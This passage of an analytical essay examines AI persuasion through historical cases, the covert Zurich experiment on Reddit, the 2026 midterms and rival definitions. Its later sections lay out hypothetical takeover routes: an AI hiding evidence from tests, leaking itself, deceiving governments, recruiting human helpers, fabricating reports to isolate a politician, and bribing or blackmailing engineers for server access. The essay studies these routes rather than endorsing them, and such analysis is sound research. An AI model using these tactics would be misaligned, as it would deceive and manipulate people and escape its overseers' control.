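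The captors got a lot of compliance this way but few conversions. Julius Segal, who studied the soldiers for the army, classed about 15% as collaborators and about 5% as active resisters, with everyone else in between. Roughly 4,400 Americans went home at the end of the war, and only 21 refused. Some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear a court martial. Most of the 21 later left China.

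Even if many prisoners of war refuse to go home, that doesn't prove anyone persuaded them. In the Korean War, about 14,000 Chinese prisoners held by UN forces, some two-thirds of the total, refused to return. Many had earlier fought for the Chinese Nationalists, and anti-communist prisoners ran some of their compounds and beat or killed men who wanted to go back.

The civilian prisons had a deeper effect. Some Americans still believed their own confessions when they crossed into Hong Kong, but for most of them the belief faded. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed 25 Westerners from the same prisons, judged that the programme had largely failed to win them over to communism. Allyn and Adele Rickett, an American couple released in 1955, were among the exceptions. Two years later they wrote a book defending their captors. But they had in fact passed information to American officials,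 so their confessions had not been invented.

By French and Raven's test, most of the soldiers' collaboration was a response to leverage, since it ended when the captors lost control of them. The civilians' fading beliefs are harder to classify, because release both freed them from the guards and returned them to Americans who thought communism was evil. Schein believed that a new conviction lasts only if the people around someone support it, so even a sincere conversion could have faded after release.

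Schein's title, *Coercive Persuasion*, describes two methods with different purposes. The captors used force to stop the prisoners from leaving, then used argument, repetition and group pressure to try to change their beliefs. Even with a captive audience, they converted very few.

### Hitler and Rasputin

People who believe in extreme persuasion often cite leaders who seemed to hypnotize their followers, and Hitler is the usual example. In 1919 he was an obscure corporal with no money. Within two years, his speeches had made him so valuable to a tiny Munich party that he could resign and demand dictatorial powers over it as a condition of returning.

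Hitler's speeches did much less for the party nationally until circumstances changed. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. His speaking can't have improved enough in four years to explain that rise, but unemployment had grown from under two million to more than five million. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert studied where he spoke before five national elections and found that his speeches had a negligible effect on the party's vote, except in the presidential runoff of 1932.

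Control of the radio also mattered. Maja Adena and colleagues found that radio hurt the Nazis while the republic's governments ran it and helped them after they took it over in 1933. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a history of antisemitism and seem to have backfired where there was little. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor less than three months after an election in which the Nazis had lost two million votes, and from then on Hitler controlled the police as well as the radio.

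His speaking may still have mattered. A comparison between districts can't detect an effect that spread across the whole country through newspapers and party members. Without his early speeches, there might have been no organization to benefit from the Depression.

Rasputin, a Siberian peasant, had no army, office or fortune when he met the Russian imperial family in 1905. The heir to the throne had haemophilia, and the Empress Alexandra came to believe that Rasputin's prayers stopped the bleeding. He kept her trust for about a decade, even though police reported on his drinking and ministers begged the tsar to send him away. During the First World War she pressed the tsar to appoint ministers Rasputin liked, though historians disagree about how much he decided.

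Rasputin seemed to offer Empress Alexandra her son's life, and she was already inclined to believe in holy men, so his influence over her is less astonishing as persuasion than it looks. If he ever let her think that his prayers depended on her favour, he was using leverage, or at least bluffing. Aristocrats had introduced him at court, and his political power came entirely from her position. He couldn't talk the tsar out of going to war in 1914, and he never won over the nobles, some of whom murdered him in 1916.

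Hitler and Rasputin are famous because they succeeded. Munich had many other beer-hall speakers and Russia many other wandering holy men, nearly all of them now forgotten. When thousands of people try, one who happens to speak during an economic depression or meet a desperate mother at the right moment can look superhuman without being much more gifted than the rest. The two careers are better evidence that talk can win someone an initial position, which then brings leverage, than that anyone could persuade people at will.

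### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider.

According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it appeared on the forum after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. The summary ranks the AI against expert commenters, who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

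| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 98th |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 96th |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 75th |
| Human comments | 3% | |

The 3% is a poor standard because the AI posted the best of 16 drafts, which few people on Reddit do. The ranking among experts is a fairer comparison, and the AI's place in it is impressive for models that are now about two years old. Still, some experts did better, which is hard to reconcile with the summary's statement that the AI beat every known benchmark of human persuasiveness.

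The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because somebody later deleted them. If people tend to delete posts when the replies annoy them, the exclusion made the AI look better. A delta is easy to give and may mean only that the poster learned something interesting, and nobody checked what the posters believed a month later.

The AI had no material leverage over anyone, but its audience was unusual because they had come to the forum asking for counterarguments. The AI also lied, using accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas for invented testimony, which is persuasion in the narrow sense but not honest argument.

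The posters hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. An expert interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) accepted that researchers can sometimes proceed without consent if no other method would work, but said they must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. The expert said researchers also need permission from whoever runs the community, but the Zurich team hadn't asked the moderators.

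Swissinfo reported that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and had recommended informing participants as much as possible and following the rules. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it considered the risks to users minimal. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team promised not to publish the results and stopped using the data.

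Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the study is more realistic because it was unethical, since an AI trying to take power would lie too. That is a fair reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't excuse the researchers. Because the AI lied, the study is better evidence about deception than about the power of argument.

### The 2026 midterm elections

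*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI has not transformed politics, despite the Reddit results from 2024. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the November 2026 midterms. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

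This argument is weaker than it looks. AI-generated advertisements lack the conversation that made chatbots persuasive in experiments. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls would already have counted anyone the advertisements won over early, and a four-point polling error could hide a late effect of one or two points.

Tadepalli also points to propaganda operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations rated above 2 on a six-point scale for how far they spread. Many operators had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations mostly failed to find an audience, so they provide little evidence of how well AI would have persuaded people who saw the posts. OpenAI also began publishing these reports in 2024, when its models were much weaker.

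Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters came closer to the experimental setting. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one run by Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a million targeted voters would produce 17,000 responses and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Even on the generous guess that one in five long conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain at most 680 votes from them.

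Poor results may be partly due to the medium. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought in October, had also concluded that AI persuades much better in experiments than in the world. The article sorts persuaders into four rough tiers: the median human, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans, and the superhuman. Linch places AI between the first two, with moderate uncertainty, because its visible effects on the world seem too small for a higher tier.

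In that estimate, Linch counts deception, relationship-building, mass persuasion and even the discovery of new religions as well as winning arguments, so an AI could be more persuasive than anyone in a chat and still rank low overall. Linch's examples of the best humans include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, but both negotiated with great military and economic power behind them. An AI without a country would look like a worse diplomat than Kissinger even if it talked just as well. Visible effects also depend on who uses a system and what they ask it to do, so they are a better measure of impact than of ability.

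### How few people will talk politics with a chatbot

Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people's attention. In survey experiments, they found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. They then tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta. An advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with the chatbot reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two. Without the payment, about $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations.

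From these figures, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign between $48 and $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. Simon cites almost the same range to show how cheap AI persuasion has become. But the comparison assumes that chatbots keep their full experimental effect in the real world, while advertisements keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts the researchers consulted. At the median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, much less than chatbots.

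People who already use chatbots rarely bring up elections either. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test, which shows that covert persuasion can have a larger effect when the topic is sure to come up. Before the eight weeks in which their chatbot mentioned basic income only when a chance arose, they paid users to discuss social media with it. Some users got a version with hidden instructions to present social media more positively. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign.

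### Is attention a form of leverage?

One explanation for the gap between laboratory and field results is that attention, trust and access are forms of leverage, and experimenters supply them to the AI. This explanation has some merit. Participants stay in the chat because researchers pay them, much as Schein's prisoners stayed in the discussion because guards kept them there. In both cases, someone used an incentive or force to keep the listener there and relied on talk to change the listener's mind.

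Attention alone isn't leverage, because holding someone's attention for 14 minutes doesn't let a chatbot make them worse off for disagreeing. Trust isn't leverage either, unless the persuader threatens to withdraw the advice or friendship that goes with it. Access can be leverage if the persuader controls something the listener wants. For example, a company would be using leverage if it made students sit through a political argument before its chatbot would help with their homework.

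Attention and trust seem better described as resources that a persuader may earn or buy. Talking a stranger into listening is already persuasion, unlike paying them to listen.

In the contests between AI and humans, the researchers gave both sides the same paid listeners. The weak results in the field are a good reason to doubt that AI will move voters as much as it moved participants, but they don't show that AI is less skilled than the people it beat. They would show that only if humans were better at getting people to listen in the first place, and perhaps they are. Tadepalli notes that a canvasser has to get a voter's attention before the voter shuts the door. People who are good at this had no advantage in a study where the listeners were already paid to listen.

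### Influence that nobody notices

Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen an unknown account change somebody's mind with an AI-written one-liner. Most people would say no, but they would say the same if it happened often and nobody noticed. The users of r/ChangeMyView never said they suspected that AI had written the Zurich comments. A Reddit spokesperson, however, told Research Live that the company had been able to identify most of the accounts.

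Known cases of AI propaganda probably include too many failures, because clumsy attempts are much easier to spot than skillful ones. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Lists of charismatic leaders have the opposite bias, since they include too many successes.

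Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check whether a company's chatbot has started to give more politicized answers to the same questions, as a way to catch the company steering its users. This should work if the chatbot treats all users alike. It would work less well against a system that tried to persuade only a few chosen people, because an auditor probably wouldn't be one of them.

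The lack of visible effects is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. If a widely used system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and someone were using it that way, the results would be hard to miss. But polling error could hide a shift of one percentage point, which could still decide a close election. Election results also can't show whether an AI could win over the few engineers who guard it, just as polling the Russian public's opinion of Rasputin could not have measured his influence.

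## Choosing a definition when writing about AI risk

In November 2026, Tadepalli wrote that AI systems are, on paper, "superhuman at persuasion". Three weeks later, Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, wrote that they were "well within the human range". Both cited the contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues pitted AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers, and both think AI persuasion has had little visible effect on the world so far. They mostly disagree about what "superhuman persuasion" means. Tadepalli uses "persuasion" to mean communicating information and opinions directly, and compares AI with the best people researchers could find. Linch also counts abilities such as diplomacy and corporate politics, and won't call a system superhuman until it is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

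Either usage is defensible, but someone who read only those two phrases would think that one of the writers had the facts wrong.

### Definitions that researchers use

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Coercion gives people "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of injury. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could at least theoretically resist. It includes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, described this definition of persuasion as a middle position between writers who include force and threats and those who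 include only rational argument.

A modest bribe doesn't fit anywhere in this scheme. An engineer can easily resist $50, so the offer isn't coercion, and if she is comfortably off, it doesn't exploit her circumstances. It meets the description of persuasion, but it is neither evidence nor a trick. Requiring that people be able to resist is also a problem because an argument that nobody could resist would not count as persuasion. The word "theoretically" may solve this problem, since anyone can refuse to listen.

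El-Sayed and colleagues left coercion and exploitation out of their study because AI's abilities in both were still largely hypothetical. This exclusion was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that Smith and colleagues have given one AI agent the tools to threaten another.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen adopt nearly the same scheme and explain why they want a definition that is neither very broad nor very narrow. People and AI systems who try to change someone's mind in an experiment usually mix honest and dishonest methods, and the boundary between the two is often unclear, as when somebody supports a case with true but carefully selected facts. Jones and Bergen also point out that AI researchers already use "persuasion" this way, which is a good reason for other researchers to do the same but doesn't help outsiders much.

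They also separate deception from *strategic* deception. In their terms, a chatbot that makes up a statistic by accident deceives its user, because the user ends up with a false belief. It deceives strategically only if it would have told the truth when rewarded or instructed to do so. This definition avoids the question of whether an AI can intend anything. The distinction matters for forecasts because a system that misleads people at random is unlikely to gain much power by doing so.

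Akbulut and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and distinguish two harms. Manipulation always does "process harm", because it undermines a person's reasoning. It does "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Suppose a chatbot uses false statistics to frighten a man into seeing a doctor, who finds a real tumour. By this account, the chatbot has done him process harm but not outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues keep coercion separate from manipulation, but they describe persuasion as covering "any form of influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour", which, taken literally, includes coercion such as a mugging.

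Simon defines persuasion as changing people's attitudes, beliefs or actions "with nothing more than a conversation", by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation separately. On that definition, an AI that wins a debate with false claims is only partly persuading. Linch's broader definition includes changing what people expect others to do. For example, if an AI convinces a general that all the other generals support a coup, he may join it. If the AI tells every general the same thing, the claim may become true. Linch excludes "unskilled" coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun at someone, and unskilled payment.

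Google DeepMind's researchers want to keep chatbots from harming their users, so they care most about distinguishing honest talk from dishonest talk. A writer who asks whether an AI could take power also needs to distinguish talk from leverage.

### Three candidates

A writer on AI risk could reasonably choose any of these definitions:

- **Broad:** any influence through communication counts, including bribes, threats and lies.
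- **Narrow:** only changes in how someone sees or weighs their options count, not changes in what the options bring.
- **Skill-based:** any means count, but the AI's ability is only the margin by which it outdoes a human in a resource-matched comparison.

The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose researchers ask an AI and a skilled human to get engineers to give them access to a server, and vary how much each persuader can offer. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

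| Money available per engineer | Engineers who agree with the AI, out of 100 | Engineers who agree with the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 55 |
| $1 million | 98 | 98 |

Under the broad definition, the AI with $1 million per engineer is nearly irresistible. Under the narrow definition, only the row without money counts, and there the AI does twice as well as the human but still fails with 80 engineers. Under the skill-based definition, the AI leads by ten engineers, five or none, depending on the budget. Anyone who uses that definition has to say which budget they mean, because a large enough bribe hides differences in skill.

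### The case for each

The broad definition suits people who have to guard against every route to harm. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post, quotes a well-known story by Yudkowsky in which an AI designs DNA sequences and emails them to laboratories that make them to order. The AI then needs at least one human who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into helping, and the story works equally well with any of the three.

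The main problem with the broad definition is that it can count a persuader's budget as part of its capability. *levels of superpersuasion*, the post that ranks persuaders from subhuman to arbitrary behavioural control, gives "I'll give you £1M to let me out of the box" as an example of an ordinary attempt at persuasion. Any chatbot can already type that sentence, but it doesn't have the million pounds. If somebody gave it the money, its score would rise sharply although the model hadn't changed. A regulator who wanted to know whether this year's model was more dangerous than last year's would learn very little from such a score.

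The narrow definition avoids this problem because it describes a property of the system itself. A model copied to another server keeps its conversational skill but may not keep its access to money. The definition also fits most of the experiments, in which the AI can only chat.

But it can hide real routes to harm. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interests and show them the evidence. Someone who knows what many people want can also arrange trades among them and keep a share of the gains. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democrats' leader in the US Senate when the job brought plenty of blame and almost no formal authority. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades and found swaps that gave senators the seats they wanted. The senators knew that he had arranged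 the swaps and that he might be less helpful in future if they displeased him. He became very powerful even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

Some of this is persuasion in the narrow sense. If two senators each prefer the other's seat and can swap on their own, telling them so only points out an option they already have. But once Johnson could decide which swaps went ahead, he had leverage over both senators. A test of talk alone would measure how well he explained a deal but not his control over who got one, which was probably more important.

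Binder thinks an AI could play Johnson's role with far more people, which could be dangerous even if the AI never lied. Each person would gain from their own deal but would prefer that the AI not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose all the benefits of their own deal and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting theirs. Competition between AIs might keep the share each takes from its deals small, although Binder worries that a slightly better dealmaker would use its profits to increase its lead.

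The skill-based definition handles Johnson's case better. The two previous leaders held the same office and both lost their seats, which allows a rough comparison between people with similar resources, though they faced different political circumstances and Johnson could also trade votes for campaign money. Still, it is hard to explain the difference by the office alone. The definition also makes Linch's exclusion of "unskilled" bribes more precise. A bribe is unskilled if it would work just as well coming from anyone else with the same money.

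The difficulty is holding resources equal. A useful rule is to count something as a resource if the researchers could give it to the other side. They can give money, a list of phone numbers, a file on the target or another hour with the listener, but not quick thinking. They can't give trust either, so a comparison that involves trust has to begin with two persuaders the listener doesn't know and run for a very long time while they build it.

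When the comparison starts matters in other cases too. If an AI begins with a secret it can use for blackmail, the human it is compared with should get the secret as well, but if the AI finds the secret during the test, it deserves credit for finding it. The earlier the comparison starts, the more of the AI's resources count as achievements. An AI that earned $10,000 in its first month and spent the money on bribes in its second would get credit for both. The test would then measure general competence more than persuasion, though that may be what someone worried about AI takeover wants to measure.

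### Eight cases

The table applies the three definitions to an AI trying to get an engineer to give it access to a server. Since the skill-based definition allows any means, its column lists what a human would need for a fair comparison with the AI.

| What the AI does | Broad | Narrow | What a human rival would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a sound argument that access would let it fix a real fault | Yes | Yes | The same facts and time |
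| Lies about a fault that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | The same time, and permission to lie |
| Gives a true warning that hackers will wipe the server tonight unless somebody patches it | Yes | Yes | The same knowledge of the hackers |
| Bluffs that it has embarrassing photographs and will publish them | Yes | Yes, awkwardly | An equal reputation for getting hold of such things |
| Blackmails her with private messages that it really has | Yes | No | The messages, unless the AI found them during the test |
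| Pays her a $10,000 bribe | Yes | No | $10,000 |
| Withdraws affection, as a companion chatbot that turns cold until she agrees | Yes | No | An equally close relationship, or as long to build one |
| Relies on trust earned by a year of useful work, so that she doesn't check what it tells her | Yes | Yes | An equally good record, or a year to build one |

In both the warning and the blackmail, the AI tells the engineer that something bad will happen unless she gives in. The narrow definition covers the warning but not the blackmail, because the AI controls the danger only in the blackmail. American courts distinguish predictions from threats in roughly the same way.

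The bluff works on the engineer just as real blackmail would, so a researcher would do better to count bluffs separately from arguments. If people think that AI can get into anybody's phone, an AI's bluff may also be more believable than a person's, even if the AI has never hacked anything.

The trusted adviser would join the companion chatbot if it hinted that the good advice would stop unless she opened the server.

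### One takeover scenario, step by step

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation in which several companies are close rivals and AI's powers of persuasion and manipulation play a larger role. Its main character is Agent-4, a system that has developed long-term goals that conflict with those of OpenBrain, the fictional American company that built it. Deep-1, from the company DeepCent, is the leading Chinese model, and Elara-3 is an American rival. All the dates are in 2027.

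| When | What happens | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|
| September | Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's security, decides to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it | None |
| Early October | The copy tells Deep-1 about its predicament and gives it research insights, and the two join forces | Exchange |
| Late October | In tests ordered by the US president, Agent-4 hides evidence against itself and casts suspicion on Elara-3 | Talk, with tampering |
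| Late October | Deep-1 steers Chinese experts towards doubting the American test results | Talk |
| Early November | Agent-4 leaks itself online, so that any government with enough computing power can run it | None |
| Early November | It tells leaders of several dozen countries that the US shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and warns them that the US wants to rule the world | Talk |
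| Early November | It offers those leaders technological and military advances | Exchange |

Agent-4 threatens nobody in these steps. A threat would show governments that it was an enemy while they could still refuse to run it. Other stories do include threats. According to SuperSummary's guide to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable gets the use of 2,000 specialised chips through some combination of stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. The book doesn't specify the mixture, so its story doesn't depend on blackmail.

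In the AI Futures Project's story, Deep-1's persuasion succeeds largely because of circumstances. Deep-1 can mislead the Chinese experts because it already handles DeepCent's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. Chinese leaders find its version of events appealing because they already believe the US wants to dominate the world. The other governments are afraid of falling behind and have no comparable AI. A gifted human diplomat with the same technology to give away might well get them to listen too.

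So Agent-4 is clearly a superhuman persuader in the broad sense. It is uncertain whether it would be one in a resource-matched comparison, because no human in the story has the same things to offer. None of these steps requires it to be superhuman in the narrow sense, although the story assumes that it far surpasses human experts in many other fields.

In this scenario, talk leads to leverage, which leads to more talk. Deep-1's misleading advice damages the credibility of the American tests, which makes other countries more willing to listen to Agent-4. If they run Agent-4 on their national data centres, it gains computing power, perhaps a way into their military systems and, in the scenario's words, "the ears of hundreds of powerful and easily-manipulated humans". By then it would be almost impossible to separate what Agent-4 had achieved through talk from what it had achieved through leverage.

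### How little persuasion might be enough

The essay *slightly super persuasion will do* describes an AI that backs several human proxies. Such an AI wouldn't need to persuade everybody. The essay argues that even if Lenin and Hitler took power largely through luck, an AI would need less of it because it could back several people. It also argues that an AI could wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did when he failed for years until a war gave him one. The essay expects AI itself to cause crises too, for example by putting many people out of work.

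The essay considers the heads of AI companies the obvious first targets. They tend to expect good things from AI and, like everyone else, are fond of what they helped create. One successful conversation with one of them would give an AI a great deal of leverage, because an AI that controlled such a company could hide spyware in the code it writes for customers almost everywhere.

A simple model shows why a small advantage in persuasion could matter. Suppose an AI starts with five human helpers, and each helper introduces it to ten people. If 9% of those people agree to help, each round brings in fewer helpers than the last, and recruitment stops at about 50. If 11% agree, each round is larger, and recruitment continues until the AI runs out of people or somebody raises the alarm. The numbers are invented, and real acquaintances overlap, but a recruiter just below the 10% threshold needs only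 a small improvement to cross it. Researchers would need several thousand conversations with each persuader to tell 9% from 11%.

The essay's evidence that people are so easy to recruit is weaker. It relies on cases of "AI psychosis", in which people become devoted to a chatbot and act in its interests, sometimes wrecking their own lives. The essay accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and supposes that smarter models will affect people closer to the average. A commenter observed that the people they had seen fall for a chatbot were mostly older women, whereas an AI seeking power would have more use for security experts and engineers, who tend to be younger men. That is one person's impression, but even a very large group of devoted followers may not include anyone with the access the AI needs.

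Another commenter asked what an AI would do with its power if it still needed humans to keep the electricity on, and whether this would be much like a chief executive imposing a set of values on everyone. Someone replied that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could run everything without humans, and then take over. This is possible, but it would be much harder than winning over one executive, because the AI would have to keep many people fooled until the robots were ready, while others had good reason to check whether it was safe.

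*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a subtler route. A busy politician has an AI that gives excellent advice. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him, falsely, that his longtime adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences. The AI has also fabricated a think tank report that describes the adviser's foreign policy ideas as consistently misguided. Constituents are writing in about an issue the adviser told him to ignore, but the AI wrote some of the letters and amplified the rest. When he asks it for evidence on the other side, it shows him the worst arguments available.

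The essay says that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, and that this would probably be enough. It doesn't claim that the AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

One commenter compared the AI to politicians' human technical advisers. These advisers are often biased too, since they may exaggerate the threats that their own fields study, and they have some influence, but they haven't destroyed any democracies. The essayist replied that human advisers rarely reach so many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still do most of the thinking about whether to believe them. An AI that summarised a politician's documents and chose what he saw would leave him less able to do that thinking. The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a system that capable, but thought it was odd to call this persuasion, because the argument hardly depends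 on how good the AI is at persuading.

The author had already partly conceded the point, writing that the AI might not need to be that good at persuasion. Comparing the AI with a human who has the same resources suggests that the commenter is right about the word. If a dishonest human adviser had the same record of good advice and the same control over the politician's inbox, the politician would probably believe the human too. The danger comes mainly from the AI's position, and an experiment with strangers would miss it entirely. Several of the essay's remedies fit this reading because they limit the AI's position, such as using AIs with conflicting goals to catch one another's lies and not giving copies of one AI a huge shared memory across a government.

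*Risks from AI persuasion* also leaves open whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, as one example of the difficulty of making AI do what people want, or as one of many ways the world may change. It does describe persuasion as useful for understanding the danger from AI.

### What to specify

The narrow definition seems the best default for writing about AI risk, because it fits most of the experiments and whether a system meets it doesn't depend on how much money the system has. A writer who adopts it should discuss bribery and blackmail separately. But a writer can make a clear claim about AI persuasion under any of the three definitions by specifying the means, the target, the request, the resources and the human standard of comparison.

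The means are the methods a definition allows the AI to use, which may include lying, paying or threatening. The right safeguard often depends on the means. For example, limiting an AI's access to money will make bribery harder but won't stop it from lying, and training it to be honest won't stop it from making generous offers.

It also matters who the target is and who chooses them. Suppose 1% of engineers would do what an AI asked. Its chance of persuading one particular engineer is then 1%, but if it can approach 500 of them without being reported, its chance of finding at least one who agrees is over 99%. "The AI could persuade an engineer" might describe either situation.

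The request could be anything from a higher rating for a policy to a password or support for a coup. Success with one request is weak evidence of success with another. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. A definition is more useful if it states what the person would give up or risk by agreeing, and whether they could reverse it later, as they could with an opinion about a tax but not with a password they had shared.

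Resources include money, time with the listener, information about them, and a way to reach them. *levels of superpersuasion* notes that personality cults have relied on things like a poster on every street corner, which an AI wouldn't automatically have. A writer should say which resources the AI starts with and which it has to acquire.

A writer should also say which humans the AI has outperformed. If the task is one that no human has tried, such as holding ten million conversations in a week, it is better to say so than to call the AI superhuman.

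Instead of writing that AI is already superhuman at persuasion, someone could write that in text chats with strangers whom researchers had paid to take part, AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. A forecast can be just as specific. One might predict that by 2028, an AI that can lie but not pay or threaten will get at least one of 500 engineers to copy a confidential file within two weeks, and will succeed with more of them than an expert human con artist given the same contact list and the same amount of time. That forecast may well be wrong, but a company could test it with a fake file.
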